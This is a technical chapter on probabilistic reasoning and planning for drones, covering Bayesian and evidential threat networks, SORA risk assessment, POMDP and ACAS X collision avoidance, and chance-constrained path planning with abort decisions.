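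The standard BIC score, or Bayesian information criterion, measures how well a network fits the data and subtracts half the logarithm of the number of cases for each free table entry. With a small sample, this penalty can exclude real links. Suppose two cues in the aircraft example are weakly dependent, and an arrow between them would improve the fit by 0.05 per case but add two free entries. With 20 cases, the gain is 1.0 and the penalty is 3.0, so the arrow is left out. With 200 cases, the gain is 10 and the penalty is 5.3, so the arrow is kept. A network learned from little data will therefore tend to treat related cues as independent, which makes it overconfident.

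### Feeding a path planner or advising a crew

Gao, Ren and Chen (2012), in *Developing an effective algorithm for dynamic UAV path planning*, connected a dynamic network to a planner. In their simulations, a drone crosses an area where a moving threat may appear suddenly, and the drone has incomplete information about it. The graph can change between time steps, gaining variables when a threat appears and losing them when it vanishes. Díaz de León Torres and colleagues describe the design in more detail. The threat probability is at the top of the network, like the aircraft's course in the example above. The nodes below it include the distance to the threat, whether that distance is growing or shrinking, the angle between the drone's and the threat's directions of motion, and how complete the information is. A Kalman filter, which estimates motion from noisy position readings, fills in missing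 values.

The threat probability then goes to a model predictive controller, which plans a short way ahead, carries out the first part of the plan and then plans again. Computing each new position took less time than flying to it, so the method could run in real time. Gao and colleagues call its performance excellent, but they tested it in two-dimensional simulations with the threat represented as a circle. *MPC three-dimensional dynamic path planning for UAV based on DBN threat assessment* extends this kind of planner to three dimensions, again in simulation. *Situation assessment model for UAV disaster relief in the city* puts the changing graph to civil use, with a separate classifier that first sorts the hazards that appear during a relief flight.

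A network can also be used to advise people. Frey, Attmanspacher and Schulte (2022), in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network and Markov Decision Process*, built a software assistant for helicopter crews who direct several drones. A dynamic Bayesian network rates the threats, and a Markov decision process, a model for choosing actions over time when the current state is known, proposes tasks for the drones. Frey (2024), in *Taktische Analyse- und Aufklärungsassistentin (TakARA)*, describes an experiment with such an assistant. The participants were six staff members of the institute's helicopter simulator and six army officers. They first assessed six situations on their own, then looked at the assistant's output for seven more and said whether they agreed.

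On average, participants accepted up to 77% of the threat ratings and 71% of the proposed actions. Agreement fell to about 33% in one situation, where participants wanted to re-observe objects that a drone had recently seen. The assistant treated the drones as too valuable to use in this way, but most participants disagreed. Because the disagreement was about losses, a better threat estimate would not have resolved it.

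Agreement is a weak test of a threat estimate. In the second part, participants saw the assistant's answer before giving their own, which may have drawn them toward it. In the first part they often disagreed with each other, and for one object their answers covered every threat category. Frey also found that the participants ended up ignoring terrain, which the network includes. We can't tell from the experiment whether terrain should be included, because the situations had no true threat level to compare with.

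### Safety of flight and the SORA method

Bayesian networks for civil drones mostly estimate the danger that a drone poses to others or to itself. *Predictive Analytics for Modeling UAS Safety Risk* (2013) models a hypothetical case in which a small drone loses its radio link while inspecting a bridge and hits it. The network combines causes from the aircraft, the operation, the crew and the environment. *Safety of Flight Prediction for Small Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018) compares three networks that assess a flight's safety from the state of the aircraft and the weather. Two are static, one with probability tables set by the user and one with learned tables, and the third is dynamic with learning. The dynamic network predicted safety best.

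Regulators use a different tool, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) from the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS). An operator classifies the risk to people on the ground and in the air, which leads to one of six assurance levels. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) recommends safety objectives for each level. Europe's aviation safety agency has since added this edition, version 2.5, to its guidance, according to BRM's *SORA 2.5*.

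SORA works with classes instead of probabilities. Usach, Vila and Gallego, in *Trajectory-Based, Probabilistic Risk Model for UAS Operations*, supply the missing numbers for an earlier version. Their estimate for each point on a route has three factors:

risk per flight hour = rate of impacts × people struck per impact × probability of death if struck

For the ground risk, the second factor is the local population density times the area the falling aircraft would cover. The example aircraft has a wingspan of 16.6 meters and would cover about 230 square meters, so an impact where 1,000 people live per square kilometer would strike 0.23 people on average. The last factor is one, the worst case. Bayesian networks provide the rate of impacts from navigation errors, autopilot faults, pilot errors and loss of the radio link. Controlled and uncontrolled airspace have separate networks.

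If the link fails in flight, the operator can enter the failure and the network updates everything that depends on it. On a simulated 199-nautical-mile mission in eastern Spain, the average risk was 4.67 × 10⁻⁴ per flight hour before any fault was known and 7.39 × 10⁻⁴ once the link was lost. Equipment that detects and avoids other aircraft cut the first figure to 5.23 × 10⁻⁵.

These results depend heavily on how often the link is assumed to fail. Usach and colleagues assume one failure an hour on average, which gives a probability of 0.632 that the link fails within an hour. The first risk figure is almost exactly 0.632 times the second, so nearly all the risk in the fault-free case comes from possible link failure. If the link failed once in 100 hours on average, the same figures would imply a risk below 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, instead of about 1 in 2,000. Usach and colleagues state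 that their data are illustrative and that the output needs validation. Their comparison between equipped and unequipped aircraft is more informative than the absolute numbers.

*A Bayesian Network Augmentation of JARUS SORA 2.5* (2026) keeps the official SORA method's fixed rules and outputs, including the ground and air risk classes and the assurance level, and adds a network only where the operating conditions are uncertain. The network uses the mission's characteristics and the observable conditions as evidence, and assigns probabilities to factors such as disturbances on the ground and in the air. The paper demonstrates the approach on a drone inspection of an aircraft at Riga Airport.

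Keeping the official outputs makes the network easier for a regulator to accept but limits what the network can change. Two flights in the same class must meet the same requirements even if the network gives them very different risks. The extra information helps only with choices that the class leaves open, such as which hour to fly. The paper describes itself as a proof of concept and does not claim to predict accidents better than SORA. Little earlier work is available for comparison, since *Approaches to Cybersecurity in UAS in the SORA Process* (2026), a review of studies up to mid-2025, found little use of Bayesian networks in the SORA studies it covered.

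### Two cues from one source

As with the hazard detector's repeated frames, the network can count the same evidence twice. If the survey drone runs two tracking programs on the same camera images and the network gives each program its own node, two reports of a steady bearing raise the belief after the first reading to 0.50 instead of 0.20, and the drone gives way at once.

Unlike a plain scoring rule, a Bayesian network can represent the problem correctly. If the second program always repeats the first, an arrow from the first report to the second gives the second a probability of one under both hypotheses, so it adds no evidence. If the reports share only some errors, a common parent such as "haze in the image" can explain both reports. However, each additional yes-or-no parent doubles the number of table entries that someone must supply. The designer also has to know about the link, which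 tends to be hard to detect in small data sets.

An extra parent can also deal with cues repeated over time. If distance were a second parent of the bearing cue, each reading of a steady bearing from a distant aircraft would carry less weight.

### Leaving some belief unassigned

Each entry in a Bayesian network's probability tables must be a single number, but an expert may say only that something happens "in 10 to 30% of cases". Benavoli and colleagues handle such statements with evidential networks, which replace probabilities with belief functions. A belief function can assign part of the total belief to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. Belief functions also come up in the dispute over computed collision risk.

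Under one of their rules, an aircraft not following a filed flight plan is unfriendly in 10 to 30% of cases. The network assigns 0.1 to "unfriendly", 0.7 to "friendly" and 0.2 to "either". If it had no information at all, it would assign everything to "either". A Bayesian network would instead need a prior, perhaps of 0.5 each, which would look the same as a result based on good evidence for even odds. A large share on "either" is a reason for a drone to observe the aircraft again.

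Benavoli and colleagues note that belief functions can't be used directly to make decisions. They therefore divide the unassigned belief equally among the possibilities it covers, which here gives a probability of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 that the aircraft is unfriendly. This probability doesn't show how much belief was unassigned, although the drone can use that information before it decides.

Combining two suspicious signs can also lower the estimated probability that an aircraft is unfriendly. The network has a second rule, with the same numbers, for an aircraft that fails to answer an identification signal. Dempster's rule combines the two belief functions by multiplying their assignments, discarding contradictory combinations and rescaling the rest. If both signs are present, the probability that the aircraft is unfriendly falls from 0.2 to about 0.08, because each rule assigns more belief to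 "friendly" than to "unfriendly".

A Bayesian calculation can give the opposite result. Suppose 5% of aircraft in the area are unfriendly and either sign alone raises the probability that an aircraft is unfriendly to 20%. Each sign then multiplies the odds by 4.75, and two independent signs together raise the probability to 54%. The results differ because the two rules leave out the base rate. An evidential network could include the base rate as further evidence, but the expert's percentages would then have to be restated to avoid counting it twice.

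Evidential networks don't solve the problem of shared sources either. Benavoli and colleagues assume that variables with no direct connection are conditionally independent, and they keep the additive threat score inside the network.

### Tests outside the simulator

Díaz de León Torres and colleagues concluded in 2019 that these networks had shown promise in laboratory experiments but that nobody had tested them in real situations. One of their closest examples to a field test used a ground robot. Its network learned to distinguish cyberattacks from physical attacks and normal operation using 17 monitored quantities, such as battery voltage and the arrival times of data packets, with 70 data sets for training and 30 for testing. Díaz de León Torres and colleagues also point out that people can follow a network's reasoning through its graph. This helps engineers find a bad entry, but it doesn't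 show whether the stated probabilities match what happens.

Some civil work has since used records of real flights. *Analysing the risks of an unmanned aircraft accident near airport* ranks the causes of drone accidents with a Bayesian network and finds that control system failure is the most critical. Its case study uses operating data from near Guanghan airport in China.

For the survey drone, a direct test would compare the stated probabilities with the courses that real aircraft flew, as Bickel and Kim did for rain forecasts. This would be slow because conflicts are rare. If 1 encounter in 1,000 is a conflict, 10,000 recorded encounters will contain only about ten. The entries for passing aircraft are much easier to check, since nearly every encounter involves one. They include the chance of a steady bearing from a passing aircraft, which moved the final belief in the worked example from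 0.87 to 0.60.

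## Choosing actions from beliefs: planning models and collision avoidance

After one alarm, the survey drone's belief in a hazard is 0.154, and continuing has a lower expected loss (3.08) than diverting (5). But the drone could hover and take a second frame before it decides. Suppose this adds 1 to the loss, and the second frame's errors are independent of the first's.

The second frame will raise an alarm with probability 0.154 × 0.9 + 0.846 × 0.05, or about 0.18. The belief would then rise to 0.77 and the drone would divert, at a loss of 5. If the frame shows nothing, the belief will fall to 0.019 and the drone will continue, with an expected loss of 0.38. The expected loss from looking again is therefore

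1 + 0.18 × 5 + 0.82 × 0.38 ≈ 2.21

This makes a second look the best of the three actions. If taking the second frame carried no penalty, the loss would be 1.21. The value of information is therefore 3.08 − 1.21 = 1.87, so the drone should take the frame as long as the penalty is no more than 1.87.

This value comes entirely from the chance that the frame will change the decision. If there is an even chance that the second frame repeats the first one's result, a second alarm raises the belief only to just under 0.25, and the drone would continue whatever the frame showed. A second look from the same spot is then worth nothing, but moving to a viewpoint with independent errors would still be worth up to 1.87.

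### States, readings and beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) extends this calculation to any number of steps. Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes*, use the standard definition, which has six parts:

- The states s are the situations the world may be in, such as a hazard or a clear route.
- The actions a are the drone's options, such as continuing, diverting or looking again.
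- The observations o are the possible readings, such as an alarm or silence.
- The transition model T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′.
- The observation model O(s′, a, o) is the probability of reading o after action a has led to s′.
- The cost function gives the loss from taking action a in state s.

After each action and reading, Bayes' rule turns the belief b into a new belief b′:

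b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

The sum is the same motion step that moved probability between the cells of a search map, and the factor in front of it is the likelihood. The solution is a policy, which assigns an action to every belief to minimize the expected total cost.

The policy assigns an action to each belief because the drone never observes the state. The latest reading alone is not enough to choose an action, since the same alarm should lead to a second look when the earlier belief was 0.01 and to a diversion when it was 0.154. If the models are correct, the belief contains everything in the past readings that matters for the future, so the drone does not need to store the readings.

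With two states, the expected loss of any plan is linear in the hazard probability p. It is 20p for continuing, 5 for diverting, and 1.25 + 6.25p for looking once, then diverting after an alarm and continuing after silence. The policy chooses the plan with the lowest expected loss at the current belief. Two thresholds therefore replace the earlier threshold of 0.25. A drone that can look only once more should continue when p is below about 0.09, look when it is between 0.09 and 0.60, and divert when it is above 0.60.

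### Why planners approximate

A plan for several steps must specify an action for every sequence of readings. With three actions and two possible readings, there are 3 plans for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four. Exact solvers discard plans that are not the best at any belief, but too many can remain.

The number of states also grows quickly. A full description of two aircraft takes 26 quantities, so even two values for each would give 67 million states. Temizer and colleagues reduced the description to five quantities and 6,768 states. With 17 possible accelerations, a solver still needed days to produce a first POMDP policy. With three accelerations and 3,366 states, it started in about an hour and found acceptable policies in three to five hours.

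That solver is a point-based method, which computes the best plan only for a sample of beliefs that the drone could reach. In *Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance using Continuous-State POMDPs*, Bai, Hsu and colleagues avoid the grid of states by solving their models directly with Monte Carlo Value Iteration. Their stated reason is that algorithms for discrete states cannot handle so many dimensions.

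Both methods do the heavy computation before the flight, whereas online tree search does it during the flight and only for the current belief. The planner draws possible states from the belief, simulates each action, branches on the readings that might follow, and continues to a set depth. It averages the losses back up the tree to score each possible first action, carries out the best one, takes a real reading and searches again. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Using Monte Carlo Real-Time Belief Space Search* (2009) applied this kind of search to aircraft. Vivaldini and colleagues note that plans computed offline often degrade when the models are inaccurate or data are scarce, while online planners can use what the drone has just seen. However, the drone must finish the search before it has to act.

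QMDP requires the least computation of the common approximations. It chooses actions as if the drone will know the state after its next action. It first solves the problem for a drone that always knows the state, which is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), and then averages each action's loss over the current belief. In the hazard example, a drone that learned the state by looking would lose 6 if there were a hazard and 1 if there were none, so QMDP estimates the loss from looking as 1.77 instead of 2.21.

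QMDP would assign 1.77 to a look even with the lens cap on, because it assumes that any delay reveals the state. If every later frame repeated the first, the belief would stay at 0.154 and the drone would hover until its battery ran low. The error is smaller in collision avoidance when good readings arrive every second regardless of what the aircraft does.

Temizer and colleagues tested several planners on 15,000 simulated encounters, which they generated from a model based on nine months of US radar data. They measured safety by the risk ratio, the probability of a near midair collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A near midair collision means two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. In the table, the fixed rule is to climb if the other aircraft is below and descend if it is above. TCAS is the system airliners carry.

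| Planner and sensor | Risk ratio | Mean vertical speed (feet per second) |
|---|---|---|
| No avoidance | 1 | 4.3 |
| TCAS | 0.061 | 5.1 |
| MDP with a simple tracker, transponder data | 0.0033 | 4.5 |
| POMDP, transponder data | 0.0028 | 14.1 |
| POMDP, radar | 0.063 | 23.6 |
| Fixed rule, radar | 0.051 | 19.2 |
| POMDP, camera | 0.035 | 28.6 |
| Fixed rule, camera | 0.047 | 19.5 |

With transponder data, which give an accurate altitude, the MDP was almost as safe as the POMDP and maneuvered much less. The comparison slightly favors the MDP because the group tried eleven penalties for its vertical speed and reported only one POMDP result. The margin over TCAS is also partly artificial, because the simulated drone responded at once while TCAS had to wait five seconds for a pilot to respond.

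Planning for information matters more with a camera, which covers only a narrow vertical band ahead. The POMDP policy for the camera pitched the drone up and down early in an encounter without being programmed to, which helps it find aircraft outside that band. QMDP wouldn't be expected to do this, since it assigns no value to a better view. The radar policy, however, was slightly less safe than the fixed rule, so a POMDP solver's approximate policy isn't guaranteed to beat a simple rule.

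### ACAS X and its table

The main deployed use of these ideas is the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), the successor to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines, assumes pilots respond after five seconds, and applies a large set of rules. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how this logic failed over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. TCAS instructed one crew to climb, but the pilot followed an air traffic controller and descended into an aircraft whose crew was obeying TCAS. The system did not reverse its advice to the second aircraft.

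ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of costs. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that engineers account for uncertainty about future movements when they compute the table in advance, and that the system accounts for uncertainty about current positions when it consults the table in flight.

The version that gives vertical advice describes an encounter by the difference in height, the two vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. In the model, the other aircraft accelerates at random and the pilot's response time varies. A near collision carries a large penalty, while issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory carries a small one.

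Engineers compute the table by dynamic programming, which works backward from the moment of a possible collision. Suppose two aircraft collide only if they are at the same height when they meet. A collision carries a penalty of 100, and each step with an advisory carries a penalty of 1. Without an advisory, our aircraft keeps its relative height with probability 0.5 and drifts up or down one level with probability 0.25 each. After an advisory to climb, it rises one level with probability 0.8, two levels with probability 0.1 and not at all with probability 0.1. An advisory to descend has the same probabilities in the opposite direction.

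One step before the meeting, the cost for an aircraft at the same height is 50 without an advisory and 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 11 with one. The lower figure, 11, becomes the cost of that position. The cost is 1 for an aircraft one level away and 0 for one two levels away. Two steps before the meeting, an advisory at the same height therefore has a cost of 1 + 0.1 × 11 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.9. The rest of the table follows in the same way.

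| Steps before meeting | Same height, no advisory | Same height, best advisory | One level apart, no advisory | One level apart, best advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 11 | 25 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 2.9 | 3.25 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.34 | 1.31 |

Three steps before the aircraft meet, it is best to wait if they are at the same height but to issue an advisory if they are one level apart. Aircraft at the same height may well drift apart by themselves, and waiting shows which way they are moving. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that the ACAS X table has the same feature, which surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. Their collision problem needed as many as 10 million states, but the computation took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

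In flight, the tracker produces a belief, which is a set of weighted samples of the possible positions. ACAS X uses the QMDP method, which averages the table's costs over this belief and chooses the action with the lowest average. Suppose that two steps before the aircraft meet, ours is equally likely to be one level above or one level below the other. Climbing has a cost of 1.1 if our aircraft is above and 10 if it is below, because climbing from below takes it through the other aircraft's height. The average is 5.55, and descending has the same average. Doing nothing has a cost of 3.25, so the system issues no advisory, although it would issue one if either position were certain. If the probability of being above rises to 0.9, the average cost of climbing falls to 1.99 and climbing becomes the best choice.

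The penalties assigned to advisories determine how often the system interrupts the crew. In the example, raising the penalty for an advisory from 1 to 2 makes waiting the better choice at both heights three steps out. For ACAS X, engineers spent 15 months alternating between simulations and changes to the logic, according to Katz and colleagues. Such penalties balance safety against disruption but do not limit a mission's total risk, which needs a separate constraint.

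### Collision risk and alerts in simulation

Near collisions are so rare that engineers have to estimate their frequency by simulation. They use an encounter model, which describes how aircraft behave close to one another and usually consists of two Bayesian networks. One samples the starting positions and speeds, and the other, a dynamic network, moves the aircraft forward in time. Estimating a probability of one in a billion by ordinary sampling would take billions of simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues describe how importance sampling reduces this number by generating dangerous encounters more often and then reweighting the results. Adaptive stress testing instead uses reinforcement learning to search for the system's most likely failures.

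Kochenderfer and colleagues report a risk ratio of 0.048 for ACAS X and 0.090 for TCAS, a reduction of nearly half. They also report that ACAS X issued 40% fewer alerts than TCAS overall, and 56% fewer when aircraft intentionally passed 500 feet apart vertically. Some of the test data came from more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert. These encounters can show which alerts a new system would remove, but not which it would add where TCAS issued none.

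The later *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* gives a smaller safety gain for ACAS Xa, the version for large crewed aircraft. The gain over TCAS was 16% to 24% when pilots followed the advisories and about 47% when one pilot did not. The number of advisories fell by about 60%. ACAS Xa did somewhat worse than TCAS in some cases, including encounters between 5,000 and 13,500 feet in which both aircraft had collision avoidance systems.

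### From airliners to drones

The drone versions of ACAS X have their own tables because many drones can't climb or descend as fast as an airliner. Their advisories use lower vertical speeds and can also include turns. ACAS Xu is for large drones, and ACAS sXu is for small ones weighing up to 55 pounds at takeoff. ACAS Xr is for helicopters and similar aircraft.

Several members of the ACAS X family have been flight-tested. Unmanned Systems Technology's *UAS Airborne Collision Avoidance System Successfully Tested* (2018) reports the first flights of ACAS sXu, at Griffiss Airport in Rome, New York, where the system detected and avoided both crewed and uncrewed aircraft. *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr* (Rorie and Smith, 2024) describes flights with two crewed helicopters that NASA completed in October 2023. All these tests used a table computed in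 advance, so they provide little evidence about online tree search.

Katz and colleagues report that the developers of ACAS Xa flew 279 scripted encounters to check the simulations and find faults. Scripted encounters have to keep the aircraft safely apart at all times, so they can't measure collision risk directly. Airline pilots then flew with the system across the United States for nine months, which led to changes in the traffic alerts and the tracker.

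Standards for the drone versions are further along than the US rules on where drones may fly. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Detect and Avoid Goes Autonomous* dates the ACAS Xu standard, DO-386, to late 2020, and a separate standard, DO-396, covers ACAS sXu. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed a rule, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the operator's sight, which now depend on case-by-case waivers. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*, the proposal would require drones to carry detect-and-avoid technology and yield to all crewed aircraft that broadcast their position over ADS-B.

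Aircraft that broadcast neither a transponder signal nor an ADS-B position are harder to avoid because a drone has to rely on sensors such as radar and cameras. These sensors gave much higher risk ratios in simulations by Temizer's group. The FAA reopened comments on right-of-way, ADS-B and detect-and-avoid in January 2026 (CSIS, *Beyond Line of Sight*). It sent the final Part 108 rule for White House review on July 10 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The rule was still under review on December 3, with a deadline that month (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

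### Active inference and jamming

Active inference is another way to choose actions from beliefs. The drone uses a model to predict its sensor readings and selects actions that minimize expected free energy, which penalizes both unwanted outcomes and remaining uncertainty. In principle, the drone can therefore favor looking again without separately calculating the value of doing so.

*Bayesian Active Inference for Intelligent UAV Anti-Jamming and Adaptive Trajectory Planning* (Krayani, Sadati and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a drone that must visit a set of places while jammers at unknown locations interfere with its radio link. First, an optimizer that knows the jammers' locations produces example routes, with and without jamming. The drone learns from these routes which visiting orders are efficient, which maneuvers avoid jammers, and how the signal changes along the way.

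During a flight, the drone compares predicted and measured signal quality. A large mismatch suggests jamming. The drone then simulates the signal for many possible jammer positions, selects the position that best explains the measurements, and follows a learned maneuver around it.

The simulated area was 1 km square, and each jammer had a range of 50 meters. The drone located jammers with a typical error below 20 meters and flew nearly as well as the optimizer. It experienced less interference than a drone trained by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that uses no model of the environment. These results support using a model of jamming but don't show that active inference is better than a POMDP planner, which the study did not test.

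The formulas in the study also make less use of uncertainty than the general theory does. The drone chooses the route that departs least from the optimizer's examples, and the formulas contain no separate term for what it would learn on the way. Jammers are the only candidate explanations for a bad signal, so the drone could mistake a building's radio shadow for a jammer.

### When the model is wrong

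All these planners depend on a model, which suggests that a policy can be only as good as the model behind it. ACAS X depends on two. The model behind its table assumes simple random accelerations, while the encounter model used to test and tune the table comes from radar data. Simulation can reveal an error in the first model if the second is right, but an error in both will go unnoticed until it shows up in real flights.

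In the worked example, suppose aircraft without an advisory keep their relative height 90% of the time instead of the modeled 50%. Three steps before the meeting, with the aircraft at the same height, waiting then has an expected cost of about 2.7 and an advisory 2.2, but the table still lists waiting as the best action. This mistake adds only about 0.5 to the expected cost because the aircraft can still climb at the next step. Checking the table again at every step limits the damage from a wrong model, as long as there is time left to maneuver.

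During approaches to parallel runways, ACAS X issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS, an increase of more than a third. Kochenderfer and colleagues attribute this to the developers not having modeled such approaches. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn that safety can degrade when pilots don't respond as the logic assumes, and they replace the fixed response with a probabilistic one.

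Temizer and colleagues found a more abrupt failure in a model that assumed the drone flew with its wings level. If the drone banked steeply, its sensor could detect an aircraft where the model assigned detection zero probability. The update then set every state's probability to zero, leaving no belief to act on. Assigning a small probability to unmodeled readings would prevent this.

The same study also shows that the objection is too strong. Its model of the other aircraft was crude, with a 10% chance at every step of a horizontal acceleration more than nine times that of gravity. Although the group had not tuned this model to the simulated encounters, the MDP with a simple tracker still cut the risk of a near collision by more than 99%. The alternative to a probabilistic model is often a worse model, such as the one in TCAS, which assumes that aircraft fly straight and pilots follow its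 advisories. The European study found that ACAS Xa had its largest advantage in encounters where one pilot ignored the advisory.

Small drones have less of the data that make such models reliable. Katz and colleagues note that encounter models for small drones draw partly on maps of infrastructure, and that designers have to rely on expert knowledge when there is too little data on a new type of aircraft. On airliners, TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a report of every advisory to maneuver, and researchers use these reports to find situations the designers overlooked. Comparable records for drones can accumulate only once many drones are flying.

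## Risk limits for a whole mission and the decision to abort

A planner that assigns a fixed time penalty to each failure will accept any risk that saves enough time. Suppose an operator sets the penalty for losing the survey drone at 500 minutes of flying. The drone will then take a shortcut that saves 10 minutes if it adds less than 2 percentage points to the probability of a crash. Raising the penalty to 5,000 minutes lowers that limit to 0.2 percentage points, but the limit for a shortcut that saves 100 minutes is still 2 percentage points. No single penalty keeps the risk below 1% on every mission.

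The penalty for losing the vehicle is also hard to set. *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2008) gives the example of a robot submarine that maps the seafloor. Its operators can't easily compare the value of a scientific discovery with the loss of the vehicle. They find it easier to require that the probability of hitting the seafloor stay below, say, 0.1%, and to let the planner find the best mission within that limit.

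Such a limit is called a chance constraint. For a mission of T steps with a limit Δ, it is

P(failure at step 1, or at step 2, …, or at step T) ≤ Δ

Failure means leaving the permitted region, for example by hitting an obstacle or entering a no-fly zone. An operator can set different risk limits for different failures. In *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014), Ono, Williams and Blackmore plan a flight for a small passenger aircraft with a 1% limit on the probability of missing its stops and a 0.0001% limit on the probability of entering a storm or a no-fly zone.

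### Dividing the limit among steps

The exact probability of at least one failure is hard to compute because it depends on how the errors at different steps are related. Planners therefore use the union bound, which states that this probability is never more than the sum of the failure probabilities at each step. If every step stays within its own risk limit and those limits add up to no more than Δ, the whole mission stays within its limit of Δ. For example, a mission limit of 1% split equally over 100 steps gives each step a limit of 0.01%.

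The planner then converts each share into a distance. If the drone's position error toward an obstacle is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the planned path must keep a margin of

m = σ × z(1 − δ)

where δ is the step's share of the risk and z(1 − δ) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability 1 − δ. For δ = 0.0001 this value is 3.72, so an error of 1 m requires a margin of about 3.7 m. An ordinary path planner can now treat every obstacle as 3.7 m larger on each side and ignore the probabilities.

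The margin depends much more on the position error than on the limit. Tightening the mission limit from 1% to 0.1% widens the margin only from 3.7 m to 4.3 m, while doubling the error to 2 m doubles the margin to 7.4 m. Gusts add to the error at every step, so it grows along the route unless the drone keeps steering back toward the planned path. Ono and colleagues include this steering in their model and allocate part of the risk limit to cases where a large error requires a stronger correction than the aircraft can make.

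The union bound holds however the errors are related, so wrongly assuming independence can't make the plan unsafe here, although it did with the hazard detector's repeated frames. But adding up the risks of each step can be far too cautious. With 100 steps at 0.01% each, the bound is 1%. The true mission risk is also 1% if no two failures can happen on the same flight, but it is 0.995% if failures are independent and only 0.01% if a flight that fails at one step fails at all of them.

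Ono and colleagues argue that most practical problems are close to the first case, since hitting one obstacle rarely means hitting another. Their argument is less convincing for a drone whose satellite position is off by the same amount for the whole flight. If that were the only error, a margin of 2.3 m along a straight wall would meet the 1% limit, but the sum would require 3.7 m.

### Moving risk along the route

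Dividing the risk equally wastes some of it on steps that are nowhere near an obstacle. Suppose one of the 100 steps takes the drone through a 6 m gap between two masts. With equal shares, the risk of hitting either mast can be at most 0.0001, which would require a 7.8 m gap, so the drone must fly around. Flying through the middle of the 6 m gap carries a risk of about 0.0027. Assigning this much to that step leaves 0.0073 for the other 99, whose margins grow only from 3.7 m to 3.8 m. The drone can then fly through the gap and still meet the 1% limit.

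Ono and Williams compare this to a racing driver who cuts close to the wall at a corner, where it saves time, and keeps well away on the straight. Their method finds the shares by repeated planning:

1. Give every step an equal share and plan the best path with the resulting margins.
2. At steps where the path does not touch the margin, lower the share toward the risk the drone actually runs there.
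3. Divide the freed risk among the steps where the path does touch the margin, and plan again.
4. Stop when the path no longer improves noticeably.

The path never gets worse from one round to the next, although the method may stop before it reaches the best possible division. Ono and Williams tested the method on the submarine, using real depth data from Monterey Bay. The submarine had to stay as close to the seafloor as possible for 20 steps with at most a 5% chance of hitting it. They measured the true failure rate in 100,000 simulated runs.

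| Method | Score (lower is better) | True probability of failure | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares with an older, looser bound | 99.3 | below 0.001% | 1.9 s |
| Risk moved between steps | 55.2 | 3.7% | 4.1 s |
| Direct optimization over 20 random samples | 51.1 | 8.5% | 481.2 s |

The older method used almost none of the permitted risk. Its bound is much more conservative than the sum of step risks, so the difference between 99.3 and 55.2 overstates what moving the risk achieves by itself. The sampling method scored best only because it broke the risk limit. With 20 samples, it could find a path that happened to avoid most of the sampled disturbances but not the rest.

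Later planners merged the two stages. According to *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for High-DOF Robots in Uncertain Environments* (2023), convex risk allocation chooses the path and the risk shares in a single optimization, which is harder to solve but avoids repeated planning.

Obstacles in the air add a further choice, because a drone can pass on either side of them. Blackmore, Ono and Williams (2011), in *Chance-Constrained Optimal Path Planning With Obstacles*, handle this with branch and bound, a search that discards a group of choices once it has proved that none can beat the best path found so far. A faster version returns a nearly optimal path and a firm bound on how much better the best path could be. They tested the approach on an aircraft avoiding obstacles.

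### Predicting when to turn back

A plan that met its risk limit at takeoff may no longer meet it after an hour of headwind. *Towards A Computational Framework for Autonomous Decision-Making in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Sankararaman and Krishnakumar, 2017) describes how a drone could keep checking whether its plan still meets the limit. The framework, developed at NASA's Ames Research Center, starts from a list of risk factors. Some come from the surroundings, such as wind, moving obstacles and loss of satellite navigation, and others from the aircraft, such as a draining battery or a failed part.

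For each risk factor, the drone uses its sensors to estimate the relevant state, such as the remaining battery charge. It then predicts how that state will change along the planned trajectory, accounting for uncertainty about wind and power use. A function G compares what the drone can do with what the trajectory requires, and the risk factor occurs when G falls below zero. The drone simulates many possible futures to estimate the probability that the risk factor will occur at each future moment and the distribution of when it will first occur. It repeats this calculation throughout the flight.

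The framework sorts trajectories into four classes:

- **Nominal and safe:** every risk factor is extremely unlikely.
- **Off-nominal but safe:** some risks are higher than normal but still acceptable.
- **Unsafe, abort:** the drone gives up the mission and returns to a landing site.
- **Unsafe, ditch:** the drone gives up the mission and comes down where it will not damage property.

Sankararaman and Krishnakumar do not fix the boundaries between the classes, which are to be set from the costs of each risk factor. Their calculations only separate safe trajectories from unsafe ones, and they leave the choice between aborting and ditching to future work.

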